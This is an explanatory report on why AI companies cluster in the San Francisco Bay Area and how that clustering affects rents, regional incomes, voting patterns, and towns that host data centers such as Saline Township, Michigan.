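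Jin and colleagues estimate that doubling a company's inventors would raise each one's output by about 16 percent. That is more than three times Moretti's figure for doubling a cluster, though the two measure output differently. Hiring more people who are not inventors is associated with lower output per inventor. To test whether the effect of colleagues is causal, Jin and colleagues used the fact that some companies recruit heavily from particular university degree programs. When one of those programs happens to produce more inventors, the company's research staff grows for reasons unrelated to its own success. This test found an even larger effect. The results come from conference slides, and the researchers could match only a third of inventors to a job history.

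*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses taxes to reach a different answer. When New Jersey raises its income tax on high earners, some of its best inventors leave, and a few go to Silicon Valley for reasons unrelated to the Valley's prospects. The paper used tax differences between states to predict where top inventors would move from 1977 to 2009. One extra arrival raised the patents of local inventors by 6 percent. The gain was 4 percent among locals who had never patented with the newcomer and did not work for the same company.

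That is direct evidence of knowledge in the air, but a top inventor's arrival is a big event in most of the areas Murata and Nakajima studied. On average, an area received one only every two and a half years. The 4 percent is also a change in the area's total patenting, so it could come from more people patenting as well as from each person patenting more. They measure the effect of a star's arrival, while Jin and colleagues measure the effect of a larger crowd, and both findings could be right if a few exceptional people do most of the teaching.

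Large companies also carry ideas between places. IBM does research in about 70 locations and Google in about 20, according to *The Geographic Expansion of Innovative Firms*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Innovation Spillovers Across U.S. Tech Clusters*, by Giroud, Liu and Mueller, found that when a cluster grows, inventors in other clusters become more productive if companies have sites in both, however far apart the clusters are. A Google researcher in New York may therefore benefit from Silicon Valley's growth without living there.

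Frontier laboratories have other reasons to be large besides learning from colleagues. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a $1 billion training run costs $100 per user with 10 million users but $1 per user with a billion. Compute contracts also favor large companies, because few companies can make commitments like Anthropic's agreement to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power in and around Memphis.

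These returns to company scale explain why there are so few frontier laboratories, but they would be just as strong if every laboratory were in a different city. The case that the Bay Area itself makes researchers better at their work is weaker. Sharing and matching remain as explanations for clustering, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that cities may still offer a larger pool of skilled workers. Inertia is another explanation. If researchers live in San Francisco because the laboratories are there, and the laboratories are there because the researchers are, neither side gains by leaving alone.

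### Changing jobs without changing cities

California courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. An engineer can resign from OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Trade secret law still forbids taking documents, but engineers remember which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor in the same city.

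California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements should strengthen both matching and learning, since people can go where they are most useful and take their know-how with them. It also means a company recovers less of what it spends on training its staff. But the rule can't explain the Bay Area's lead by itself. It applies equally in Los Angeles and San Diego, and Seattle had the third-largest cluster of computer-science inventors in 2007 even though Washington state courts enforced such agreements.

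AI workers' moves between companies are better documented than their moves between places. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace job changes from 2010 to 2022 in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained certain keywords. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most AI workers made 55.8 percent of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83 percent, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less concentrated than other hiring.

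Li and colleagues also found a company-level version of Krugman's feedback. They modeled a firm's new hires as proportional to its past hires raised to some power, then estimated that power. For AI workers in the United States it is 1.046, so a firm with ten times the past hires attracts 10^1.046 ≈ 11 times as many new ones. For other workers it is 0.965, or about nine times as many. For AI workers in Southeast Asia it is 1.239, or about 17 times as many. The American effect is small, but any power above one means that the leaders' share tends to grow.

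The leading firms change more often for AI workers than for other workers, however. Li and colleagues defined the core as the most central tenth of firms, where a firm counts as more central if it hires from firms that attract talent themselves. In the United States, 72.6 percent of the AI core was still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent of the core for other workers. In Europe, only 66.9 percent of the AI core remained, so turnover this high doesn't require California's law.

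The data can't show whether AI workers are gathering in fewer cities, because each firm is listed only by the country or region of its headquarters. The data also include only moves between firms based in the same market, so a researcher who left an American company for a Chinese one would not appear. The records end in 2022, so they miss most of the competition for AI researchers that followed ChatGPT.

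### Whether AI will loosen clusters

The ten largest clusters had a bigger share of computer-science inventors in 2007 than in 1971, despite email, nearly free phone calls and predictions that distance would stop mattering.

AI could be different because it can pass on know-how without another person being involved. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, while experienced agents gained almost nothing. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, as working near skilled people is supposed to do. The ability to invent new methods is harder to spread this way. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu found, across 20 million research articles and 4 million patents, that remote teams were less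 likely than teams in one place to produce breakthroughs. People also can't learn from a public AI model what a laboratory has never published.

Kikuchi (2025), in *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics*, puts the idea of "virtual" agglomeration into a model. In it, the knowledge that flows between two places depends on

α · d^(−φ) + (1 − α) · Q^ψ

where d is the distance between them, Q is the quality of their digital connection, and α is the weight on physical closeness. The exponents φ and ψ set how quickly each effect changes. If α is 1, only distance counts, as in Marshall's districts. As α falls toward 0, a researcher in Denver can learn as much from San Francisco as one in Oakland can.

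A second equation in the model makes virtual collaboration between two places depend on the product of their levels of AI adoption. On a scale from 0 to 1, the product is 0.81 for two places at 0.9, but 0.09 for a place at 0.9 and one at 0.1. Virtual closeness can therefore favor places that are already ahead, and the model alone does not predict whether clusters will loosen.

Using data on Tokyo's 23 central wards from 2000 to 2023, Kikuchi estimates that adopting AI raised concentration by 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and by 8.4 points in the industries most ready for AI. This is weak evidence about frontier laboratories because the study covers firms that use AI rather than firms that build it, and neighborhoods of one city rather than rival regions. Kikuchi also reports strong support for all six of the model's hypotheses, including that AI makes physical closeness less important, which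 fits poorly with the finding of greater concentration.

Automated research could have a larger effect than better communication. If AI agents do the research, a laboratory's progress depends less on how many good researchers live nearby and more on how much compute it can use. That compute can be in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

As long as agents can do only part of the work, they may make the researchers who do the rest more valuable. If agents did half of all research work instantly, research could go at most twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. Whoever did that half best would be worth a great deal. The real speedup would be smaller, since agents take time and people have to check their work. While people remain the bottleneck, laboratories will keep paying to be where those people are.

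If agents come to do nearly all of the work, a lesson that one agent learns can go into the instructions or training data of all the company's other agents overnight, wherever their chips are. It won't reach a neighboring company's agents unless somebody leaks it. This would be an extreme form of the pattern that Jin and colleagues found among inventors, with strong learning inside companies and hardly any between neighbors. AI work could then become more concentrated in a few companies while losing its economic reason to concentrate in particular regions.

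Legal ownership of the chips matters less here than the right to decide what runs on them. OpenAI rents its computing power in Abilene from Oracle under a long contract that gives it most of the benefits of ownership. Even so, the owner of scarce chips can raise the price or choose another tenant when the contract ends. Abilene would gain no researchers from this. San Francisco would keep the headquarters, many of the shareholders and the few people who decide what the agents work on, mostly because those people already live there.

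## What clustering does to incomes and politics in other regions

Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag estimated in 2017 that the gap in income per person between poorer and richer American states closed by about 1.8 percent a year from 1880 to 1980. At that pace, a gap halves in about 39 years. Between 1990 and 2010 the gap closed less than half as fast. In much of Western Europe, regional gaps have widened since about 1980. AI companies are therefore growing in economies where regional incomes had already stopped converging as they once did.

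A few places account for most of the American change. Tom Kemeny and Michael Storper, who study regional economies, found that a group of "superstar" city regions pulled ahead after 1980 while the rest of the country kept converging toward the average. The superstar regions have 32 percent of the population and 41 percent of the output, so they produce about 48 percent more per person than the rest of the country.

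### Why poorer regions stopped catching up

People who moved for better pay used to narrow the income gap between regions. When workers left Mississippi for New York, labor became scarcer in Mississippi, and wages there rose relative to New York's. This works only if ordinary workers gain financially by moving, and many no longer do.

Graduates still move, but mostly to cities that already have many graduates. Differences in the share of adults with a degree accounted for 22 percent of the variation in income per person among American metropolitan areas in 1980 and 57 percent in 2019. Part of this relationship exists because graduates earn more than other people wherever they live, so a city with more of them has a higher average income even if they don't make their neighbors richer.

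David Autor, an economist at MIT, showed in 2019 that workers without degrees earned considerably more in dense cities than in rural areas in 1980, but that most of the difference was gone by 2015. Cities used to have plenty of factory and clerical jobs that paid well and didn't require a degree. As those jobs disappeared, people moved into work such as cleaning, catering and security, which pays about the same in small towns as in cities.

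Housing costs take up much of whatever premium is left. Ganong and Shoag compared lawyers and janitors in the New York area with those in the Deep South. In 1960 both groups were much better off in New York after paying for housing. By 2010 lawyers were still around 40 percent better off there, but janitors were slightly worse off. They attribute the change to local rules that limit building, which cause high demand to raise prices instead of adding residents.

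Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Storper disagree with Ganong and Shoag, arguing that less educated workers leave expensive cities mainly because the jobs for them have gone, and that high house prices result from where the good jobs are. If they are right, new apartments in San Francisco would mostly house more graduates, whereas Ganong and Shoag's account implies that janitors from Mississippi could move in too. Autor's finding that the urban wage premium for less educated workers has shrunk supports Rodríguez-Pose and Storper. But New York's janitors still earned more than the Deep South's before housing costs, which supports Ganong and Shoag.

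### San Francisco in 2026

San Francisco lost more than 60,000 residents between 2020 and 2022. Its population has since grown, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring and require most employees to work in the office at least some of the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'A million dollars over asking'* (2026).

San Francisco's median rent was $3,446 in June, 16.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026). Over the same year, rents rose 0.8 percent across California and fell 1.5 percent nationally. The San Francisco increase was about $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. A worker without a degree who earns $45,000 elsewhere and could earn 10 percent more in San Francisco would gain $4,500 a year before tax, which is less than that one year's rent increase.

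Estimates of the rent increase vary a lot with the apartments they cover. CoStar's *San Francisco apartment rents surge into summer* (2026) reports that asking rents were up 11 percent in July, while ABC7 San Francisco cites figures from the rental marketplace Zumper that show one-bedroom rents up nearly 23 percent and two-bedroom rents up nearly 26 percent. The increase affects even well-paid technology workers. A software engineer at Meta who lives in the cheaper county to the south told Fortune (2026) that paying $4,000 a month in rent would leave nothing to save for retirement.

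Buyers face a similar problem. The median San Francisco home sells for $1.7 million, nearly four times the national median of $440,600, and buyers paid entirely in cash for about a third of the homes sold in the Bay Area from April through June. Daryl Fairweather, chief economist at the real estate company Redfin, told CNN that AI differs from earlier technology booms because its wealth goes to a smaller group, the employees and investors of mostly private companies. That wealth could grow quickly once those companies go public, and NPR's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to do so.

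So far, the steepest home price increases are in a few upscale neighborhoods. Mike Simonsen, chief economist at the brokerage Compass, told NPR that the increases will spread as people who can't afford California move to places like Texas and push up prices there. If so, a boom in San Francisco will benefit homeowners in Texas and raise housing costs for renters there.

AI money only partly explains why San Francisco's rents have risen. The city has built few apartments in recent years, and The Real Deal's *SF rents up 13% as LA prices fall* (2026) names supply as one of the main reasons rents rose there while they fell in Los Angeles. Austin, Texas, is also a technology hub, but CoStar News' *Two tech hubs, two trends* (2026) describes how a glut of new apartments pushed its rents down while San Francisco's rose. A city with a growing industry can still be affordable to newcomers if it builds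 enough housing.

San Francisco residents may be the first to object to AI's concentration in their city. Insurance Journal's *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (2026) reported in June that the local job market was much weaker than the housing market, which suggests that few people share in the boom. At the time, Californians faced a possible ballot measure to tax billionaires, and housing was a central issue in the governor's race.

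### Who uses AI, and where

A region can benefit from AI without having an AI company, because people anywhere can use it, but the benefits may spread slowly. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* reports that 30 metropolitan areas have two-thirds of American AI job postings. It cites research by Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that new technologies take around 50 years to spread fully across the country, and that the places where they began keep the most skilled jobs for decades.

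Use of chatbots is spreading much faster. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on conversations with its model Claude, and since 2025 it has compared places with this measure:

usage index = place's share of Claude use / place's share of working-age population

On an index of Claude use relative to population, a place that uses Claude in proportion to its population scores 1. In the first comparison of American states, Washington, D.C., scored 3.82 and Mississippi 0.21, so people in Washington used Claude about 18 times as much per person as people in Mississippi. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state uses Claude equally per person, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025. At that rate, use per person would even out across states in two to five years.

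In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30 percent in August 2025 to 24 percent in February 2026. That share would be about 10 percent if every state used Claude equally. Because the pace had slowed, Anthropic lengthened its estimate of how long states would take to even out to five to nine years. The June edition, the latest, does not update the comparison.

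These forecasts come from a simple model in which a state's index moves toward 1 every three months:

next index = (current index)^β

The smaller β is, the faster states converge. Anthropic first estimated it at about 0.77. A state that starts at 2 would then fall to 1.7 after three months and about 1.3 after a year. With a β of 0.99, which Anthropic takes as typical of important twentieth-century technologies, the same state would still be at about 1.4 after 17 years. The 0.77 estimate rests on two samples taken three months apart. Chance can make states seem to converge over such a short time, since a state that scored unusually high in one sample will tend to score closer to the average in the next.

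Countries that use Claude less are not catching up with those that use it most. The 20 countries with the highest use per person had 45 percent of all population-adjusted use in August 2025 and 48 percent in February 2026. India is second to the United States in total use, but it accounts for only 5.8 percent of the total, according to Anthropic, though it has more than a sixth of the world's people.

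Early users may also get more out of AI. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after Anthropic controlled for task, country and choice of model. If practice explains this, regions that start late will stay behind for a while after everyone has access. The evidence is thin because Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and because people who found it useless had already dropped out of the earlier group.

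All these figures cover one company's product, which programmers use heavily. In the January data, the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the differences between states. A general measure of AI use would probably show smaller gaps, because ChatGPT and Gemini have far more users who aren't programmers.

European data suggest that workers' own use of AI spreads more easily than companies' use of it. Buarque, Casas and colleagues mapped six indicators of AI across European Union regions. Workers' exposure to AI and their own use of it were widespread, but AI patents and adoption by companies were concentrated in a few rich regions. An accountant in a poorer region may therefore use a chatbot every day while their employer hasn't reorganized any work around it, and without that reorganization the region's output may barely change.

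### Forecasts, and a warning from Beijing

Most forecasters expect AI to widen the gaps between regions. Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026) predicts that major cities with large professional services sectors will gain most, while industrial and rural areas will struggle because they lack skills. Second-tier cities would have to compete with the largest ones for skilled workers.

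This forecast treats being able to use AI as an advantage. But the same workers who are best placed to use AI are often the ones whose work it can do. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with three kinds of workers: those who build AI, those whom it can replace, and those, such as nurses, whom it helps but can't replace. Since AI can do the second group's work, their pay can't stay above the price of AI, which falls as AI improves. During the transition, the pay gap between the people who build AI and those it replaces follows

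builders' pay / replaceable workers' pay ∝ A^(1/α)

where A is the productivity of AI production and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the builders' labor in producing AI. If α is 0.5, a doubling of A quadruples the gap. Nurses' pay simply keeps pace with the economy.

The model has no regions, but mapping its workers gives a different picture from Oxford Economics'. The builders are in a few headquarters regions, and nurses are everywhere. The replaceable workers, such as routine programmers and legal clerks, are mostly in big cities, so a city's output could rise while pay falls for many of its office workers.

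Something like this may have happened in Beijing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,995,615 online job postings from 2018 to 2024, along with five AI models' ratings of how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do. The most exposed neighborhoods were in the technology, finance and business districts of the city's core. These neighborhoods continued to attract highly educated workers, but the wages advertised there fell.

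To test whether AI was the cause, He and colleagues compared neighborhoods by how exposed their 2018 jobs were to AI, using a year before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2020 and 2021, wages in more and less exposed neighborhoods moved together. In 2023, neighborhoods with exposure one standard deviation higher had wages about 17.5 percent lower than the earlier pattern would predict. In 2024 the difference was about 10 percent and no longer statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that AI made skilled work easier for others to do, while graduates kept arriving to compete for the skilled work that remained.

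A fall of 17.5 percent within a year looks too large and too fast for AI alone. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese companies opened their main chatbots to the general public only in August 2023. Wages in the exposed neighborhoods had also peaked in 2021, when the government was cracking down on technology companies. He and colleagues control for the crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump, and their estimate barely changes. However, their second method failed a test of whether wages in exposed neighborhoods had moved in step with wages elsewhere before ChatGPT. The study also uses advertised wages, which can differ from what workers are paid. It is better evidence that exposed city centers can fall behind than of how much AI lowered their wages.

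Even if He and colleagues are right, the gap between rich and poor places could narrow without anyone in the poor places being better off. In Beijing, wages in the least exposed neighborhoods held roughly steady while those at the top fell.

### Places that don't matter

Income gaps between regions can lead to political conflict, though they don't always. Rodríguez-Pose made the best-known argument for this link in a 2018 article, "The revenge of the places that don't matter." For years, economists and governments had favored big cities as the main sources of growth and advised people in declining places to move. Many couldn't move or didn't want to leave their families and homes, and they came to feel that nobody in power expected their towns to have a future. According to Rodríguez-Pose, they responded by voting for Brexit, Donald Trump and populist parties across Europe.

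The argument is about poor places more than poor people. A retired machinist with a decent pension may vote against the establishment because the local factory has closed and the children have moved away. Lewis Dijkstra, Hugo Poelman and Rodríguez-Pose later compared votes for parties opposed to the European Union across more than 60,000 electoral districts, and found that long-term economic and industrial decline, low employment and a less educated workforce were all associated with more votes for these parties.

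This pattern can't show that decline caused the votes. Perhaps the people most open to new ideas leave declining towns, and those who stay would have voted the same way without the decline. To rule this out, researchers need an economic shock that came from outside and hit some places harder than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. China's rise as an exporter comes close to meeting these conditions.

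### What Chinese imports did to votes

David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi studied American elections from 2000 to 2016. They and other researchers in this field measure a region's exposure to Chinese imports by adding up, over all industries,

(industry's share of the region's jobs) × (growth in Chinese imports per worker in that industry)

Suppose Chinese furniture imports grow by $20,000 for each American furniture worker. A town with 20 percent of its jobs in furniture then has an exposure of $4,000 per worker, and a city with 1 percent has $200.

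Imports could also rise because an American industry was failing for its own reasons. The four economists therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict American imports from China, since those exports should reflect China's growing strength rather than problems in American industries.

In "Importing Political Polarization?", David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that voters in areas more exposed to Chinese import competition moved toward the Republicans in presidential elections, watched more Fox News, and were more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress. Exposed districts with a white majority moved toward conservative Republicans, while those with a nonwhite majority tended to elect liberal Democrats. In a related analysis, the same economists estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania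 in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so many modest influences could have decided the election. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen similarly estimate that Clinton would have carried the same three states if industrial robots hadn't spread in the years before the vote.

In Europe, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found similar effects with a similar method. They estimate that in the 2016 Brexit referendum, which Leave won with 51.9 percent, support for leaving the European Union was about 2 percentage points higher in British regions with one standard deviation more exposure. In a companion study of 15 Western European countries from 1988 to 2007, exposed districts moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties. In both studies, people seemed to vote on how their region was doing, not only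 on whether their own job was at risk.

The main rival explanation is culture. The political scientist Diana Mutz followed the same American voters from 2012 to 2016 and found that losing income or a job barely predicted who switched to Trump. Anxiety about the standing of white Americans, and of the United States in the world, was a much better predictor. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed the data and argued that they don't separate economic from cultural motives so clearly.

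Both explanations can be partly right. If people vote based on how their region is doing, a study of individual job losses will miss much of the economic effect. When the same shock pushes white and minority districts in opposite political directions, economics alone can't explain the votes. Imports may have created the discontent, while people's identities and the available parties may have shaped how people voted.

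The timing of voters' responses also suggests that a regional economic shock can help whichever party offers to do something about it. Yi Che, Justin Pierce and colleagues studied congressional elections after the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent in 2000. They found that exposed counties first moved toward the Democrats, who were more likely to vote for limits on imports. The shift toward the Republicans became clear only later.

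### Whether AI would repeat the pattern

Chinese imports hurt factory towns most, whereas generative AI mainly affects office work. Mark Muro and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it could change half or more of the tasks of roughly four in ten workers in San Jose and San Francisco, but only about three in ten in places with less office work, such as Las Vegas and Toledo, Ohio. If these changes lead to losses, voters in prosperous cities would have the most reason to be angry.

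Exposure to AI also varies much less from place to place than exposure to imports. In the furniture example, one place is 20 times as exposed as another, but San Jose is only about 1.4 times as exposed to AI as Toledo. Import competition could close a town's main employer and leave the next county untouched. Office work exists everywhere, so any losses from AI may divide people by occupation more than by region, since an insurance clerk in Des Moines would have the same complaint as one in Hartford.

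Graduates who lose work to AI may also react differently from factory workers, because they can move more easily and tend to vote more. So far, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap*, only 5 percent of US workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer only if the economy grows faster than it ever has.

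Discontent could still grow in declining towns that lose few jobs to AI, if their incomes stagnate while wealth accumulates in San Francisco. Rodríguez-Pose's argument covers this case, since it rests on people's sense that their place has no future. The import studies don't cover it, because they measure harm from competition, not resentment at other people's gains. Data centers could change this by bringing AI into places with few other links to the industry. Brookings' *AI on the ballot* (2026) treats decisions about where to build them as an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

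Nobody appears to have tested whether the clustering of AI companies has changed votes in other regions. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* examines where exposed workers live and how they vote, so it shows which party's voters have the most at stake. To show that AI changed votes, researchers would have to follow places over time, as Autor and colleagues did.

Researchers would also have to separate AI's effect on voting from that of education. The places most exposed to generative AI have many graduates, and American graduates were already moving toward the Democrats before ChatGPT existed. Simply comparing places by exposure would therefore attribute to AI a shift that was already under way. Looking at other rich countries helped isolate the effect of imports, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because graduates in those countries have moved in a similar direction.

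Polls could give an earlier sign if they measured trust in AI companies by region. Sacher and colleagues instead compare what Anthropic's staff and American adults as a whole expect AI to do. In their survey, 39 percent of adults and 91 percent of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These expectations don't show how much people trust the companies, since someone in Ohio may share the staff's high expectations and trust the companies less because of them. It is still unclear whether Ohioans trust AI companies less than San Franciscans do, and a national average can't show this.

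## Towns that host data centers without controlling AI

Few Americans live near an AI laboratory, but many could end up living near a data center. About seven in ten oppose building AI data centers in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). In Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, the elected board voted against a $7 billion data center for OpenAI. The developer sued, and construction is now under way.

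### How the Saline Township project went ahead

A data center usually begins with a private deal over land. Developers look for large parcels near high-voltage lines and often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements that hide the customer's name. Residents may learn of the plan only when a rezoning request appears on a public agenda. In Saline Township, Related Digital was the developer of the 575-acre site. According to *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (Pitcock, 2025), Oracle will operate the data center as a tenant, and OpenAI will be Oracle's customer.

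The land was zoned for farming, so the data center needed the township board to rezone it. The board refused in September 2025, and Related Digital and the landowners sued. Michigan doesn't let a local government completely exclude a lawful and viable land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it and suitable land exists, as Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) explains.

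Within weeks, the board spent more than two hours in closed session with its lawyers and the planning commission, then approved a settlement. Only the township supervisor, Jim Marion, voted against it, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The board was weighing the project against what the township might lose in court. A township attorney, Fred Lucas, said "this was not a choice between do we want it or not," as quoted in WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025).

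The settlement became a consent judgment, a court order that adopts the parties' agreement. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked the court to undo it, alleging that the board had not voted in public. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the township said that the board had voted in public and that a clerical error made the vote look secret. A judge refused to let Haushalter join the case, and she and other residents filed a separate complaint in January 2026.

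That month the board rezoned the land to match the judgment, then reversed its decision. Residents wanted a referendum to overturn the rezoning, but the reversal left them nothing to overturn, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). The reversal did not affect the developer, because the judgment already allowed the project.

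Residents had even less influence over the electricity supply. The local utility, DTE, negotiated the contracts, and state regulators, not townships, oversee utilities. The site will draw more than a gigawatt, about a quarter of DTE's current peak capacity, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). DTE says existing customers' rates won't rise as a result, and the companies say Oracle will pay for all the site's battery storage. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, argues that the public versions of the contracts are heavily redacted and don't prove this.

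The tax break came last. The settlement required the board to approve one, but the two sides still disagreed about its size. Oracle wanted to halve the project's property taxes for 12 years, based on a valuation of $43 billion, which presumably includes the chips. Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, put the proposed break at $147 million a year. In July 2026 the board instead used a $4.8 billion valuation from the settlement. If the break shrinks in proportion, it is worth roughly

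147 × 4.8 / 43 ≈ $16 million a year

The board also reserved the right for taxing authorities to reclaim the money if the project breaks certain conditions. By then the township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, had announced her resignation over death threats, 404 Media reported in *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*.

Other Michigan townships decided differently. Van Buren Township's planning commission approved Google's one-gigawatt site near the Detroit airport in October 2026 (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*). Augusta Township residents did get a vote, and in August they rejected a rezoning for a data center. The developer of Google's site is now exploring another project there (Allnutt, 2026, *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project*).

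### What a town gains and what it bears

Saline Township can expect more than 2,500 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*. The construction jobs end when the building is finished. If 500 permanent jobs remain, the project will have cost $14 million per job. Gardner notes that Michigan created its local tax breaks for manufacturers that employ many people.

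Tax revenue is a more substantial gain. Related Digital estimated that the project would quadruple the township's annual property tax revenue, from about $754,000 to about $3 million. That is a large sum for a township of 2,277 residents, even after a tax break.

The main cost is electricity. Michigan Public's *Saline residents protest data center project* (2025) gives the site's planned capacity as 1.4 gigawatts. At full capacity all year, it would use

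1.4 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 12,300 gigawatt-hours

or about as much as 1.2 million American homes. Households may have to pay for some of this if the utility builds power plants and lines for one customer and that customer pays too little or leaves early. The contract terms that would settle the question are the kind of detail that utilities tend to redact.

Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. In August, its grid operator was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and around 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*. Many of these projects will probably never be built, since developers often apply in several places at once.

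Water use depends on the cooling system. Some evaporate water, while closed-loop systems recirculate it but usually use more electricity. Operators point to closed-loop designs when residents worry about wells. Critics answer that even efficient systems can strain local supplies at the scale of these data centers, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Noise comes mostly from cooling equipment and backup generators.

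The Saline Township data center isn't running yet, so nobody can measure its noise or water use. Under the settlement, the company must pay to fix neighbors' wells if its operations dry them out. Neighbors may find it hard to prove the cause unless someone measures the groundwater before the site opens.

### How much opposition there is

Gallup found in March 2026 that 48 percent of Americans strongly opposed a local AI data center and 7 percent strongly favored one. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

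Other polls have found less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 49 percent were opposed in February and March, and 61 percent in June and July. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer. Gallup's published answers were all for or against. Annenberg's neutral option probably explains much of the 22-point difference between the two polls in March.

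Most news reports about blocked projects rely on Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs and sells its full reports. Its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states. The count reached 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* attributes the spread to communities copying one another's methods, though better searching would also raise the count. The count has since levelled off at 843.

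A second firm, Relae, counts only cancellations and found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

| Count | Period | Projects | Value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years, first report | Not given | $64 billion | Blocked or delayed |
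| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| TechSpot, citing Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| McLaren, citing Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

The $64 billion figure appears twice by coincidence. In Data Center Watch's first report, only $18 billion of it was for blocked projects. The rest was for delayed projects, which developers may still build.

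Governments have also begun to pause construction before a particular project arrives. Hill County, Texas, approved a one-year moratorium in May after several developers approached it within weeks (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers, but the governor vetoed it (NationofChange, *States introduce temporary moratoriums, strict conditional restrictions pausing new construction*, 2026).

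In July, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centers by pausing state environmental permits for those of 50 megawatts or more. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order has no fixed end date (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). New York gave up little, since it has hardly any data centers (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, 2026).

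Texas had far more at stake. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until they completed an audit (Webb 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*).

### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Ballotpedia's count in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Nine of the other 40 measures were non-binding.

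*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) found that restrictions passed in 46 of 47 measures. Much of the difference from Ballotpedia's count seems to be in Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums or pauses and Ballotpedia lists three. Restrictions won about 73 percent of some 260,000 votes in Lundry's count. More than half of the measures came from citizen initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Initiatives happen where opponents are already organized, so these towns don't represent the country, although Gallup's national figure is similar.

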